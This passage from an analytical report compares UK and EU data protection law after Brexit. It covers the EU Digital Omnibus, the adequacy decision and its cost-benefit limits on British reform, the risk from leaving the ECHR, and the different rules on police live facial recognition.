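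Labour ministers have encouraged courts to stay close to EU case law. In 2024 they cancelled a change, due that October, that would have made it easier for higher courts to depart from older EU judgments. Other changes make divergence more likely. Since the end of 2023, references to fundamental rights in the UK GDPR have meant rights under the European Convention on Human Rights, which has no separate right to data protection. Where Parliament has written new wording, as it has for automated decisions, judges also have less reason to follow the EU's Court of Justice. British courts may well stay close to EU interpretations of the rules on compensation but diverge on credit scores.

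### The EU's own plans to change the GDPR

The gap between UK and EU data protection law also depends on changes to EU law. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and several other digital laws. A companion proposal on the AI Act moved faster and went through separately.

On 21 October 2026 the member states' ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating position, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against it (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The European Parliament must settle its own position before the two can negotiate, which Rudl reports should happen in February. *Digital Omnibus*, a page from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that Parliament's talks paused because its largest group, the European People's Party, was split. National leaders had wanted every pending omnibus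 package agreed by the end of 2026 (Council of the EU, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament*, 2026). This one will miss that date, and none of its changes to the GDPR is law yet.

The Commission's boldest proposal, similar to one in Britain's failed 2022 bill, was that data would not be personal for an organisation that could not itself identify the person. The member states rejected it. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a June note from the Council's presidency, warned that tying the definition of personal data to each organisation's abilities would fragment the law and make supervision harder.

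Accounts of the October text differ on the definition of personal data. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that it is unchanged, whereas Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, calls it "relative". Both descriptions have some basis, because the definition keeps its wording but the June draft already contained a new article on pseudonymisation, the replacement of names with codes. Under that article, coded data might not identify anyone to a recipient who lacks the key, as the Court of Justice had ruled in 2025.

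Some of the package would narrow the gap with Britain. The Council wants to let websites measure their audiences without consent, and British law has allowed something similar since February 2026. The Council also supports defining scientific research in law, as Britain recently did. Under the British definition, private and commercial research can qualify, according to the explanatory notes to the *Data (Use And Access) Act 2025*. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) lists changes meant to simplify the handling of "unfounded or excessive" access requests.

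The largest differences would remain. The Commission also proposed to loosen Article 22, but an early Council draft removed that change, according to *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) by the digital rights network EDRi. The presidency's June list of GDPR changes did not include it either. The Commission proposed no changes to the chapter on transfers abroad, and the June draft changed it only to help tax authorities exchange data. Supporters of reform were disappointed, and Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticizes the Council for trimming the law while leaving more to regulators' interpretation.

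EU rules could become looser than Britain's in a few areas. Under the June draft, companies would have 96 hours to report a data breach to the regulator, and would have to report it only if it was likely to cause a high risk. British law still requires a report within 72 hours unless a risk is unlikely. The Council would also create new exceptions for sensitive data in biometric verification and AI development.

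The most disputed clause concerns the use of personal data for AI. In June the presidency declined to put a special rule for AI into the GDPR's articles, partly because it might prejudge how companies weigh their interests against other people's, but by October such an article had returned. noyb's *AI* (2026), from the campaign group led by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, argues that it would make almost any use of personal data "in the context of AI" lawful. Rudl describes a milder clause, under which companies could train AI on personal data where they have a legitimate interest and people would keep their right to object. That would change little in principle, because companies can already try to rely on legitimate interests. If noyb is right, EU law would become more permissive than Britain's, which still requires a company to weigh those interests for each use. Parliament may still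 rewrite the clause.

### How much has changed

Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* calls the new rules on automated decisions and on reusing data for AI the most material divergence from the EU's GDPR since Brexit. That is probably right, though the two laws had diverged very little before. After five years they still share their basic definitions, their principles and nearly all their individual rights. A company that complies with the EU version will usually comply with the British one, apart from some additional UK requirements such as the complaints procedure.

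Britain's changes have mostly reduced the conditions on organisations. The Act did, however, raise the maximum fine for unlawful cookies and marketing calls from £500,000 to the GDPR level, and it requires online services to give more thought to children. The EU is now also moving towards fewer conditions, though more slowly and with much more argument, so the gap could narrow at some points without either side intending it.

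British law could also diverge further than the text suggests. Ministers can add to the list of recognised legitimate interests, redefine meaningful human involvement and approve new countries for data transfers without another Act, so a government that wanted real divergence would not need to repeat the attempt that failed in 2024.

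## How access to EU data limits British divergence

Conservative and Labour ministers both limited their data protection reforms partly because they wanted Britain to keep its *adequacy decision*, a European Commission ruling that personal data may flow freely from the EU to a particular outside country. The decision lets a German hotel chain store its guests' bookings with a British hosting company as easily as with a French one. Without it, the chain could still send the data but would need another legal tool, usually standard contractual clauses, which are data protection terms that the Commission has drafted for the sender and recipient to sign. Data would continue to flow freely from Britain to the EU, because Britain has approved the EU under its own law.

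### How the EU approves a country

The Commission starts by examining a country's law and how it works in practice. *Written Evidence (DAT0013)*, which Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology submitted to a House of Lords inquiry in 2024, lists the main criteria. They include the country's data protection rules, its respect for human rights, the independence of its regulator, its international commitments, and its police and intelligence agencies' access to data.

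The Commission then drafts a decision and asks the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) for a non-binding opinion. A committee of member state representatives votes on the draft and can block it. Once adopted, the decision binds every national regulator in the EU. A regulator that doubts the decision must take its objections to a national court, which can refer them to the Court of Justice, the only court that can strike the decision down.

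The standard that a country must meet comes from a dispute over American surveillance. An EU directive of 1995 allowed transfers of personal data to countries with an "adequate" level of protection but did not define the term. In 2000 the Commission approved transfers to American companies that had joined the Safe Harbour scheme. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, revealed the scale of US surveillance, and Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish regulator that Facebook was sending his data to the United States. The regulator thought the Commission's approval prevented it from acting. In October 2015 the Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbour and held that protection abroad must be "essentially equivalent" to protection in the EU. The Commission approved a replacement, Privacy Shield, but the Court struck that down too in July 2020, because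 US law did not limit surveillance to what was strictly necessary and gave Europeans no effective way to challenge it in court.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2574* (2025), which renewed Britain's approval, a country can provide essentially equivalent protection for data by different means, as long as they work in practice. The test covers "the foreign legal system as a whole", including surveillance. National security is largely the responsibility of each member state, so the Commission never had to approve British surveillance law while Britain was a member, and began to assess it only after Britain left.

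Police data needs a separate decision, under the Law Enforcement Directive. Wahl (2026), in *Commission Renewed Adequacy Decisions for Data Transfers to the UK*, explains that this decision lets police forces in the EU send data to British forces without further authorisation. It also binds Iceland, Norway, Liechtenstein and Switzerland, which are outside the EU but belong to the Schengen area, whose members have abolished routine checks at their shared borders.

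### Britain's approval from 2021 to 2031

British ministers at first wanted a special data agreement outside the adequacy system. McCullagh explains in *Post-Brexit data protection in the UK* that some Brexit supporters found adequacy hard to accept because the Commission could withdraw it and Britain would have to live with EDPB decisions without a seat on the Board. Ministers eventually gave way. A temporary clause in the trade agreement kept data flowing until the Commission adopted two adequacy decisions, one for general data and one for police data, on 28 June 2021.

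Both decisions were set to expire on 27 June 2025 because the Commission expected Britain to change its law. No other country's adequacy decision expires automatically. The general decision also left out data sent for immigration control. A month before that decision, the Court of Appeal in London had found that an exemption restricting people's data rights in immigration cases lacked the safeguards that British law required. Ministers rewrote the exemption in 2022, lost in court again in December 2023, and rewrote it again in 2024.

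As the expiry date approached, the Data (Use and Access) Bill was still going through Parliament. On 24 June 2025, five days after the bill became law, the Commission extended both decisions to 27 December so that it could assess the final text. It published draft renewals in July, and the EDPB responded on 16 October.

In the EDPB's *Opinion 26/2025 regarding the European Commission Draft Implementing Decision* (2025), which covers general data, the regulators welcomed the continuing alignment between the two systems. They did not ask the Commission to refuse renewal. They did have a long list of reservations:

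- **Ministers' powers.** Ministers can change several of the rules, including those on the regulator's governance, by regulations, which receive less scrutiny from Parliament than an Act.
- **Onward transfers.** Data that has reached Britain from the EU can move on to a third country. Britain's new test for approving such countries no longer mentions an independent regulator, enforceable rights, or the rules on government access to data.
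- **The regulator.** The EDPB wanted the Commission to watch whether sanctions work, given the regulator's preference for reprimanding police forces.
- **Encryption.** The British government had reportedly ordered Apple to keep a way of reading users' encrypted files. The EDPB had expected the Commission to address this and found that it had not.
- **Bulk datasets.** Since 2024, intelligence agencies have not needed a warrant to keep large datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. The head of the agency authorises it, and a judge checks only whether the dataset belongs in that category.

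The board adopted a companion opinion on police data, EDPB (2025), on the same day.

On 19 December 2025 the Commission renewed both decisions until 27 December 2031. The general decision now also covers immigration data. The Commission promised to pay special attention to several of the EDPB's concerns, including ministers' new powers, onward transfers, the restructured regulator and the bulk datasets, but did not name encryption orders among them. It must review the decisions within four years and, if British protection still meets the test, start the extension procedure at least six months before they expire.

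### Why the prospect of losing access could restrain lawmakers

Adequacy can restrain British law if access to EU data is valuable, the EU can withdraw it, the threat of withdrawal is credible, and British lawmakers know all this. A lawmaker who thinks only about costs and benefits would then change the law if

G > p × L

where G is the gain from the change, L is the loss if Britain lost access, and p is how much the change adds to the probability of losing it. If a reform would save businesses £100 million and losing access would cost £2 billion, the reform is worthwhile only if it adds less than 5 percentage points to the risk.

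Access to EU data is worth less to Britain than the total value of the trade that relies on it. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology put data-enabled trade between Britain and the EU at £161 billion in 2022, but most of that trade would continue without adequacy, because companies could use contractual clauses instead. Britain would bear the cost of the extra paperwork and lose the trade that companies gave up because of it. The department estimated lost exports at £210 million to £420 million a year, well under 1% of data-enabled trade.

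The EU has clear legal means to withdraw access. If the Commission thinks that British protection has fallen too low, it must tell the British government and give it up to three months to fix the problem, a deadline the Commission can extend. If the response doesn't satisfy it, the Commission can begin to suspend, repeal or narrow the adequacy decision, and in urgent cases it can act immediately. Narrowing may be the most realistic sanction, since the Commission has already done something similar with immigration data. But that episode is only weak evidence that sanctions change British law, because British judges forced ministers to rewrite the immigration exemption.

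It is harder to judge whether the threat is credible. The Commission has been reluctant to withdraw approval, and when it reviewed eleven older adequacy decisions in January 2024, it kept them all. Both American schemes ended because of a complaint by one individual, not because the Commission changed its mind. Litigation could threaten Britain's decision too, although nobody had challenged it in the Court of Justice by the time of the government's 2024 evidence. The EU also has more leverage over Britain than over other approved countries, because only Britain's access expires unless the Commission renews it.

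UK in a Changing Europe attributes Britain's retreat from bold reform to the prospect of losing adequacy. British officials had been explaining their reform plans to the Commission since 2021. In October 2024 a House of Lords committee warned about the cost of losing adequacy, and the UK Parliament's *British businesses and NHS face huge extra costs* reports an estimate that the health service alone could lose "tens of millions of pounds".

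### Working the inequality with published estimates

In its 2024 evidence to the Lords, the government estimated that the Conservative bill would save £129.3 million a year in compliance costs. Discounted at the Treasury's usual rate of 3.5%, that comes to about £1.08 billion over ten years. The government valued continued adequacy at £2 billion over the same period, with a range of £1.6 billion to £3.4 billion. On the £2 billion estimate, the bill was worth passing unless it raised the risk of losing adequacy by more than about 54 percentage points.

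The result is very different for the bill's reforms on AI and automated decisions. The government expected them to save businesses £2.6 million a year and add £5.6 million a year to output, together worth about £68 million over ten years. The reforms would cost more than they gained if they raised the risk by more than about 3.4 percentage points.

| Change to the law | Estimated gain over ten years | Added risk at which gain equals expected loss |
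|---|---|---|
| Compliance savings from the Conservative bill | £1.08 billion | 54 points (32 to 67) |
| Its AI and automated decision reforms | £68 million | 3.4 points (2 to 4.3) |
| The whole 2025 Act | £10.6 billion | None: the gain exceeds the loss even if access is certain to end |

The last row is misleading. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Data (Use and Access) Act* (2024), an assessment of the Act's costs and benefits, puts its net benefit at £10.6 billion, with a range of £3.2 billion to £20.1 billion. But that total includes benefits from digital identity services and a national map of underground pipes and cables, which Parliament could have approved without changing the UK GDPR. The gain used in the inequality should come only from the particular change that puts adequacy at risk.

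Once the correct gain is used, the result depends mostly on p, the probability of losing adequacy, and nobody has published an estimate of it. The assessment of the 2025 Act gives the cost of losing adequacy but explicitly assigns no probability to the loss and leaves it out of the net benefit. Published estimates of L, the cost of the loss, differ only by a factor of about two, but reasonable people could put p anywhere from almost zero to more than half. Different views of p may explain why two governments with the same estimates chose differently. Conservative ministers told the Lords that they saw no reason why their reforms would be incompatible with adequacy, so for them p was close to zero and the bill easily passed the test. Labour dropped several of the riskier provisions.

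L may also be too low. The New Economics Foundation's *The cost of data inadequacy* (2020) estimated that losing adequacy would cost British firms £1 billion to £1.6 billion, mainly in extra compliance work. It drew on interviews with more than sixty lawyers, data protection officers, business representatives and academics. Its estimate is at least twice the government's figure of £190 million to £460 million for setting up the contracts needed. If the think tank is right about compliance costs and the government is right about exports, the Conservative bill would fail the test once it added roughly 20 to 40 percentage points to the risk. The government's figures also leave out effects further along supply chains. But they assume that Britain would lose access at once, and a loss several years away would cost less in today's money.

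Even so, these are small sums for an economy of nearly £3 trillion. Adequacy can restrain reform of data protection law mainly because the published estimates of the gains from reform are small too.

### Finance, where Britain had little access to lose

If conditional access restrains divergence, British rules should diverge more in a sector where the EU has given little access. Finance fits that prediction. Before Brexit, "passporting" rights let banks and investment firms in London serve the whole single market. Afterwards they depended on equivalence decisions, in which the Commission finds that another country's rules for a particular financial activity match the EU's. These decisions are narrower than an adequacy decision, and the EU can revoke them.

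According to UK in a Changing Europe, Britain has 21 equivalence decisions in place for the European Economic Area, which is the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. The EU granted Britain two. It gave more to the United States and Singapore, whose rules are much less like the EU's. L was therefore small from the start, so even a high p would not have made divergence expensive. Britain did change its rules, for example by delaying new bank-capital rules. In 2023 Parliament also gave financial regulators an objective to support growth and international competitiveness.

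The order of events supports the argument, because the EU withheld access before most of these changes. But finance differs from data protection in other ways. London accounts for 38% of global foreign exchange trading, so its financial firms can attract international business without the EU, and both main parties wanted the City to compete with European centres. The EU also wanted to build up its own capital markets and rely less on London, which gave it another reason to withhold access. It might have expected Britain to diverge anyway. With only two sectors to compare, it is impossible to say how much of the difference came from access.

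The comparison suggests that alignment alone does not earn access, since the EU granted so little while British and EU financial rules were still practically identical. An offer of access restrains a country only while it expects to keep that access by behaving well.

### Doubts about the argument

The Commission may decide for political reasons. It renewed Britain's approval while relations were improving, despite the EDPB's reservations. The European Commission's press release *Commission renews decisions to allow for the free and safe flow* (2025) quotes Commissioner Michael McGrath calling Britain "an important strategic partner". If approval depends mainly on good relations, then p has little to do with British data law. A British government on good terms with the EU could reform more boldly than the argument implies, and one on bad terms could lose access without changing anything.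 The Court of Justice partly limits this discretion. The Commission had strong political reasons to approve transfers to the United States, but the Court overruled it twice. An approval granted to Britain for political reasons may therefore last only until someone challenges it in court.

Small changes can also accumulate. Nobody knows where the threshold for failing the EU's test lies, so ministers may correctly judge that each change adds almost nothing to the risk and still find after the tenth that British protection no longer meets it. The Commission's method makes this more likely, because in 2025 it looked at what had changed since 2021 and left the rest of its earlier assessment in place. The EDPB asked it to confirm that it had considered every element the GDPR requires, and to name the areas where ministers' regulations might cause further divergence.

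Britain could also fall below the standard without changing its own law, if the EU tightened its rules. The EU is instead considering looser rules, and Lewis Silkin's *EU Santa delivers expected, but still welcome, gift of adequacy this Christmas* (2025), a law firm's commentary, treats another renewal in 2031 as the most likely outcome for that reason. That seems right, but the EU can lower the standard only to a limited extent, because the Commission has to interpret adequacy in light of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which the EU cannot amend by rewriting the GDPR.

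Adequacy may not explain the caution at all, since companies dislike complying with two sets of rules anyway. The GDPR applies directly to British companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU. McCullagh cites evidence given to a House of Lords inquiry in 2017 that three-quarters of Britain's cross-border data flows were with EU countries, and that global firms were building their processes around the GDPR. On this view, business would have resisted major reform even if the Commission had no power over data flows. McCullagh connects the two explanations, since the EU's large market gives it power over both companies and governments.

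The effects of adequacy and business costs can still be separated to some extent. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reports that 92% of British businesses do not transfer data internationally, and many of those would presumably welcome lighter rules. Labour dropped the plan to let ministers set priorities for the regulator, which would have changed companies' costs very little but raised doubts about the regulator's independence, one of the criteria for adequacy. It kept the new rules on automated decisions, which some businesses wanted. Concern about adequacy explains these choices better than business costs do, although Labour may just have disliked the idea of ministers steering a regulator.

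### If Britain left the European Convention on Human Rights

The European Commission's decision to renew Britain's approval also rested partly on Britain's continued membership of the European Convention on Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, and its acceptance of the Strasbourg court's authority. The Commission called such commitments a particularly important element of its assessment, and the EDPB also listed them in Britain's favour.

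The Convention matters to the assessment because the UK GDPR now relies on it for its fundamental rights. The Strasbourg court has also strengthened the position of people abroad. It held in *Wieder and Guarnieri v United Kingdom* that a person anywhere in the world can complain to Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal about interception that a British public body carried out in Britain. For people in the EU whose data has reached a British intelligence agency, this is the kind of remedy whose absence helped to bring down Privacy Shield.

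Reform UK promised in August 2025 to leave the Convention, and the Conservatives adopted the same policy that October. Both parties mainly want to remove legal obstacles to deportation. The next general election is due by August 2029, and a country can leave the Convention on six months' notice. A new government could therefore be leaving around the time of the Commission's four-year review, due by December 2029, and well before the decisions expire in 2031.

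Leaving the Convention would not end adequacy automatically. The Commission has approved Japan, South Korea and Canada, none of which belongs to the Convention, so membership is not a general requirement. Britain would also remain bound by Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty. But the Commission would lose one of the stated grounds for its decision and would have to reassess whether British law still protected personal data from the EU. A domestic bill of rights might satisfy the Commission if people abroad could enforce their privacy rights before an independent tribunal. A bill that limited foreigners' rights in order to make deportation easier would be harder to defend, especially for the immigration data that the Commission included only in 2025.

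Police data would be at greater risk. The trade agreement between Britain and the EU has separate terms on police and judicial cooperation, which let the EU end that cooperation as soon as a British withdrawal from the Convention takes effect, without the usual nine months' notice. Losing only the adequacy decision would leave those terms in force, but EU police forces would need other legal grounds for sending data to Britain.

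The inequality suggests that access to EU data would do little to stop a government determined to leave the Convention. Such a government expects to gain political control over immigration, which has no agreed monetary value, and few voters would weigh it against a loss of about £2 billion over ten years. Access to EU data would probably have more influence on the law that replaced the Convention, since ministers could still protect the adequacy decision by keeping strong privacy rights and an independent tribunal.

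## Police facial recognition in Britain and the EU

British and EU data protection law remain similar, but their rules on police facial recognition now differ widely. Since February 2025 the EU has banned police from identifying people by their faces in real time in public places, with a few exceptions. Police in England and Wales do this regularly under general powers, and Parliament has never passed a law on it. Brexit may not explain this gap, because British police started using the technology while Britain was still a member, and Britain had an opt-out from much of the EU's policing law.

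### How live facial recognition works

Live facial recognition cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a *watchlist*, a set of photographs of people the police want to find. The High Court judgment *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026) describes how the Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main force, does this. The software converts each photograph into a numerical template. When someone walks into range, it makes a template of their face and scores its similarity to those on the watchlist.

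If a score passes the *match threshold*, which the police set in advance, the system alerts specially trained officers, who compare the two pictures and decide whether to act. If there is no alert, the system immediately deletes the passer-by's template and blurs their face on the operator's screen. The Met deletes the watchlist within 24 hours and nearly all the footage within 31 days.

A *false alert* happens when the system matches a passer-by with someone else. Raising the threshold for a match reduces false alerts but causes the system to miss more wanted people. The error rates that police forces publish usually count only false alerts, not the wanted people the system misses.

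### Deployment and errors

The Met has used the technology since 2016 and made it a regular part of its work in January 2020. By April 2026 it had made more than 2,100 arrests using it, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*. Most deployments have used movable cameras, but from October 2025 to March 2026 the force tested fixed ones in Croydon, south London. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports 173 arrests from that pilot and a 10.5% fall in local crime compared with the year before. The fall is weak evidence that the cameras reduced crime, since the comparison includes no similar area without them.

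The police are expanding their use of the technology. Foot (2026), in *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition*, reports that the Met plans dozens of fixed cameras in central London by the end of the year. The surveillance newsletter Crow's Nest (2026), in *Met Police deploys live facial recognition*, lists permanent cameras planned for Oxford Street in December. The government is spending £11 million to triple the number of camera vans in England and Wales, and its immigration officers now have their own rules for live deployments, as McConvey (2026) reports in *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement*. In November, 100 Met officers began trying out handheld devices that scan one person's face on the spot, according to Big Brother Watch (2026), a civil liberties group that opposes the devices.

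In the year to September 2025, the Met scanned more than three million faces and recorded ten false alerts, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The rate is therefore

10 ÷ 3,000,000 ≈ 0.0000033, or 0.0003%,

which is one false alert for every 300,000 scans. The other recent British figures are similar:

| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | Scans per false alert | Result |
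|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, year to September 2025 | over 3,000,000 | 10 | about 300,000 | 962 arrests |
| Met fixed cameras in Croydon | 470,000 | 1 | 470,000 | 173 arrests |
| British Transport Police, London stations | over 330,000 | 1 | about 330,000 | no correct alerts |

The arrests in the first row come from the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), and the Croydon scans from Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. The last row comes from Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026).

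An officer looking at an alert needs to know what share of alerts are false. If each of the Met's 962 arrests followed a correct alert, at most 10 of 972 alerts were false, or about 1%. At the railway stations, the software made about as many errors per scan, but its only alert was false, so the share was 100%. The difference comes from how many wanted people walked past and could be recognised by the system. A low error rate per scan therefore does not make an alert reliable where few people on the watchlist are likely to appear.

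A low false alert rate also produces many errors when cameras scan enough faces. The Met's commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, expects the new fixed cameras to scan hundreds of thousands of faces a day. At 300,000 a day, the same rate would produce about one false alert a day, compared with ten in the year to September 2025.

Even a correct alert may identify someone who is not breaking the law. At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2026, police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching the conditions they live under. The Home Office presents this as a success, but the other 79 stops led to no such arrest.

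Eight of the Met's ten false alerts in the year to September 2025 involved people from black ethnic backgrounds. The Met replied that the sample was very small and any imbalance was not statistically significant. But chance would be an unlikely explanation even if 40% of the people scanned were black, about three times their share of London's population. If each false alert were equally likely to fall on anyone scanned, eight or more out of ten would then involve black people only about 1% of the time. The software may not be at fault, because a passer-by can only be mistaken for someone on the watchlist. If black people are over-represented there, unbiased software could still produce this pattern.

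### What the EU prohibits

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, calls this practice real-time remote biometric identification. Article 5 bans police from using it in places open to the public. "Real-time" includes short delays, so a force cannot avoid the ban by running the comparison slightly later. The Act's preamble argues that such scanning can affect the private lives of much of the population, make people feel constantly watched and discourage them from joining protests.

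The Act lets a member state allow live use where it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- finding particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- finding a person suspected or convicted of a crime on a list of 16 kinds, such as murder, rape and armed robbery, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

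Police can use these exceptions only if their member state has passed a law with detailed rules, and each state may allow all of the exceptions, some or none. Police must then assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database and limit the time, the place and the people they are looking for. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police can start without approval as long as they request it within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they must stop at once and delete the results.

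The rules for searching recorded footage are weaker. Under Article 26, police looking for a suspect may ask for approval up to 48 hours after they begin. They need no approval for the first identification of a possible suspect, if they rely on verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. The crime does not have to be on the list of 16, although a search with no link to any crime, threat or missing person is unlawful. The EU has postponed these rules, along with the Act's other duties for this kind of high-risk system, until December 2027. Such searches could be large. Crow's Nest's October digest includes a report that French police were using footage from 80,000 cameras to identify rioters.

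Few member states had passed the law needed for live use by the end of 2025. Germany is the clearest example of a state using the exceptions. The state of Hesse changed its police law in December 2024, and in July 2025 its police began live scanning around Frankfurt's main station, with court approval, to find missing people, trafficking victims and people suspected of planning terrorism. Czech police switched off a system at Prague airport in August 2025, six months after the ban took effect. Hungary went much further than the exceptions seem to allow. In March 2025 its parliament let police use facial recognition against people who commit minor offences, including attending a banned march. Whether that breaks Article 5 depends partly on how soon after filming the police try to match the faces.

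### How British police obtained their rules

British police use live facial recognition under a general power to prevent and detect crime, which comes from judge-made common law. The Data Protection Act, the Human Rights Act, national guidance and each force's own policy limit how they use it. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework* (2025) points out that Parliament has set specific rules for DNA and fingerprints but not for faces.

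Ed Bridges, who lives in Cardiff, brought the first major challenge to police facial recognition after South Wales Police scanned crowds that he was in. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour. His case relied partly on the European Convention on Human Rights, which allows interference with private life only when it is "in accordance with the law", and that law must be clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. The judges found that the force's policies left officers too much discretion over whom they could put on a watchlist and where they could place the cameras. One watchlist category was "other persons where intelligence is required". The force had also failed to assess the privacy risks properly or to take reasonable steps to check whether the software was biased.

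The ruling made the police write better rules, but it did not require Parliament to pass a law. The judges also accepted that the scanning was proportionate. They thought its effect on Bridges was negligible, and that it did not become more serious because the cameras affected many other people in the same way. EU lawmakers took nearly the opposite view, citing the number of people affected as one reason for their ban, and this disagreement explains much of the difference between the two systems.

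The second challenge came from Shaun Thompson, a black community worker, and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch. In February 2024, near London Bridge, the Met's system matched Thompson with his brother, who was on bail. Although officers doubted they had the right man, they questioned him, made him prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. The Met published a new policy that September, and the claimants challenged it in November. In December the Met agreed to pay Thompson a settlement, and the claimants dropped their case against the old policy.

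The new policy allows deployments in three situations: at hotspots for crime or missing people, to protect events and critical infrastructure, and where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be at a particular place. To find crime hotspots, the Met divides London into hexagons 400 metres across. A hexagon qualifies if its crime rate, or the rate at which crime there is rising, is in the top quarter for its police district.

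On 21 April 2026 the High Court ruled for the Met, finding that the rules on purpose, place and watchlists together prevent arbitrary decisions and that a policy need not remove all discretion (*Press Summary*, 2026). This is a reasonable reading of the Convention's test, though the test is not very demanding. Since a hexagon can qualify on either measure, between a quarter and a half of every district could count as a hotspot, even in the safest parts of London. The judges refused to admit a statistician's reports on how much of the city the policy covered, because they thought its reach had no bearing on whether it was lawful.

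Page (2026) emphasises in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the judgment also leaves much undecided. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or broke equality law, so the court did not rule on either question. In Big Brother Watch's *Responding to live facial recognition judgment*, Carlo promised an appeal aimed at limiting the cameras to the most serious cases.

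British rules let police use facial recognition to search for a wider range of people than EU rules do. Suppose the police scan a busy shopping street where theft is common, and their watchlist contains a suspected shoplifter, a woman who missed a court date over a minor charge, and a man suspected of rape. The Met's policy lets officers include all three if a designated police officer approves. In an EU country that had adopted every exception the EU allows, only the rape suspect could be on the list, and a judge or independent authority would have to approve the search.

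### The plan for a British law

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, ran a consultation from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026. It received 1,261 completed online submissions and 588 separate emails, which it did not treat as representative of the public, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026).

The government responded on 4 November 2026. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) promises a statute that gives the police and other public bodies specific powers and duties. A new independent body would take over the work of existing watchdogs and check whether forces comply. In extreme cases it could seek a court injunction to stop a force using the technology. The government would also write a code of practice with the new body, and a separate one for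 businesses. It plans to include the changes in a Police Reform Bill for England and Wales, which it had not introduced by mid-November.

The Home Office also promises a law under which police may use facial recognition only when they believe wanted people "could be present in an area". That is nearly always true on a busy London street, so the condition would restrict very little unless the bill tightens it. The ministry's announcement mentions neither a closed list of serious crimes nor approval by a judge, the two parts of the EU's rules that would do most to reduce deployments like the Met's.

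William Webster, who currently oversees police use of these technologies as Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supports the plan but wants much more detail. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks which safeguards Parliament will put in the Act and which it will leave to the code, how the law will define necessity and proportionality, and whether the new body will have enough money and expertise. The choice between Act and code matters most for the durability of the rules, because a later government can usually change a code more easily than a statute.

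Civil liberties groups agree that Britain needs a law but disagree about how much it should allow. Liberty, which has long campaigned for one, welcomed the government's commitment and used its consultation response to ask for a model inspired by the AI Act, with a limited list of purposes and independent authorisation. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* calls for a ban in most cases. JUSTICE, a law reform charity, asked the government to pause a planned roll-out of 40 camera vans until it had finished consulting. The expansion went ahead anyway, so Parliament will probably vote on a technology that police already use every week, and tight limits would mean ending some of those uses.

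### Did Brexit cause the gap?

Brexit caused the gap only if Britain would have restricted its police had it stayed in the EU, and the dates make this doubtful. The Met had been using the cameras for about four years by the time Britain left, and the Court of Appeal decided Bridges during the transition period, while EU law still applied. Police in other European countries were also running trials. The Law Gazette reports that an academic study co-led by University of Birmingham researchers found that both British and European police trials lacked rigorous oversight. The laws diverged when the EU banned the practice in 2024 and Britain did not, which makes this passive divergence.

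Britain might not have had to follow the EU's ban on live recognition even as a member. A protocol to the EU treaties let Britain and Ireland stay out of EU laws on policing and criminal justice unless they chose to join. Article 6a of the protocol extends this to some EU rules on how police handle personal data, which could cover the ban because the EU adopted it under its data protection powers.

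Recital 40 of the AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs before its main text, applies the protocol to exempt Ireland from the ban on live facial recognition, the conditions attached to it, and the rule on police searches of recorded footage. The exemption also covers the ban on predicting from someone's profile that they will commit a crime, and the rules on police use of systems that sort people by traits such as race. The rest of the Act still binds Ireland, including the duties of companies that make high-risk systems. Denmark has a similar exemption in recital 41.

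Ireland's exemption applies only where Ireland is not bound by the EU rules on police or judicial cooperation that require compliance with those data standards. A search in Dublin for a local burglar would most likely fall outside Article 5. The position is less clear if Irish police are looking for someone another member state has listed in the Schengen Information System, the shared database of wanted and missing people, because Ireland takes part in that system. Britain also took part before leaving the EU. Had it stayed, it would probably have been free to use the cameras for most ordinary policing, but might have had to follow the EU's rules in some cross-border cases.

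British ministers could still have chosen to apply the ban everywhere. They had applied the EU's directive on police data to purely domestic policing so that forces would have one set of rules. This precedent is the best reason to think that membership might have made a difference. But the directive mostly required the police to handle data more carefully, whereas Article 5 would have ended most deployments of a technology that the Met considers one of its most successful tools. Conservative and Labour governments both supported the technology. It seems more likely that Britain would have kept its exemption, as the protocol allowed.

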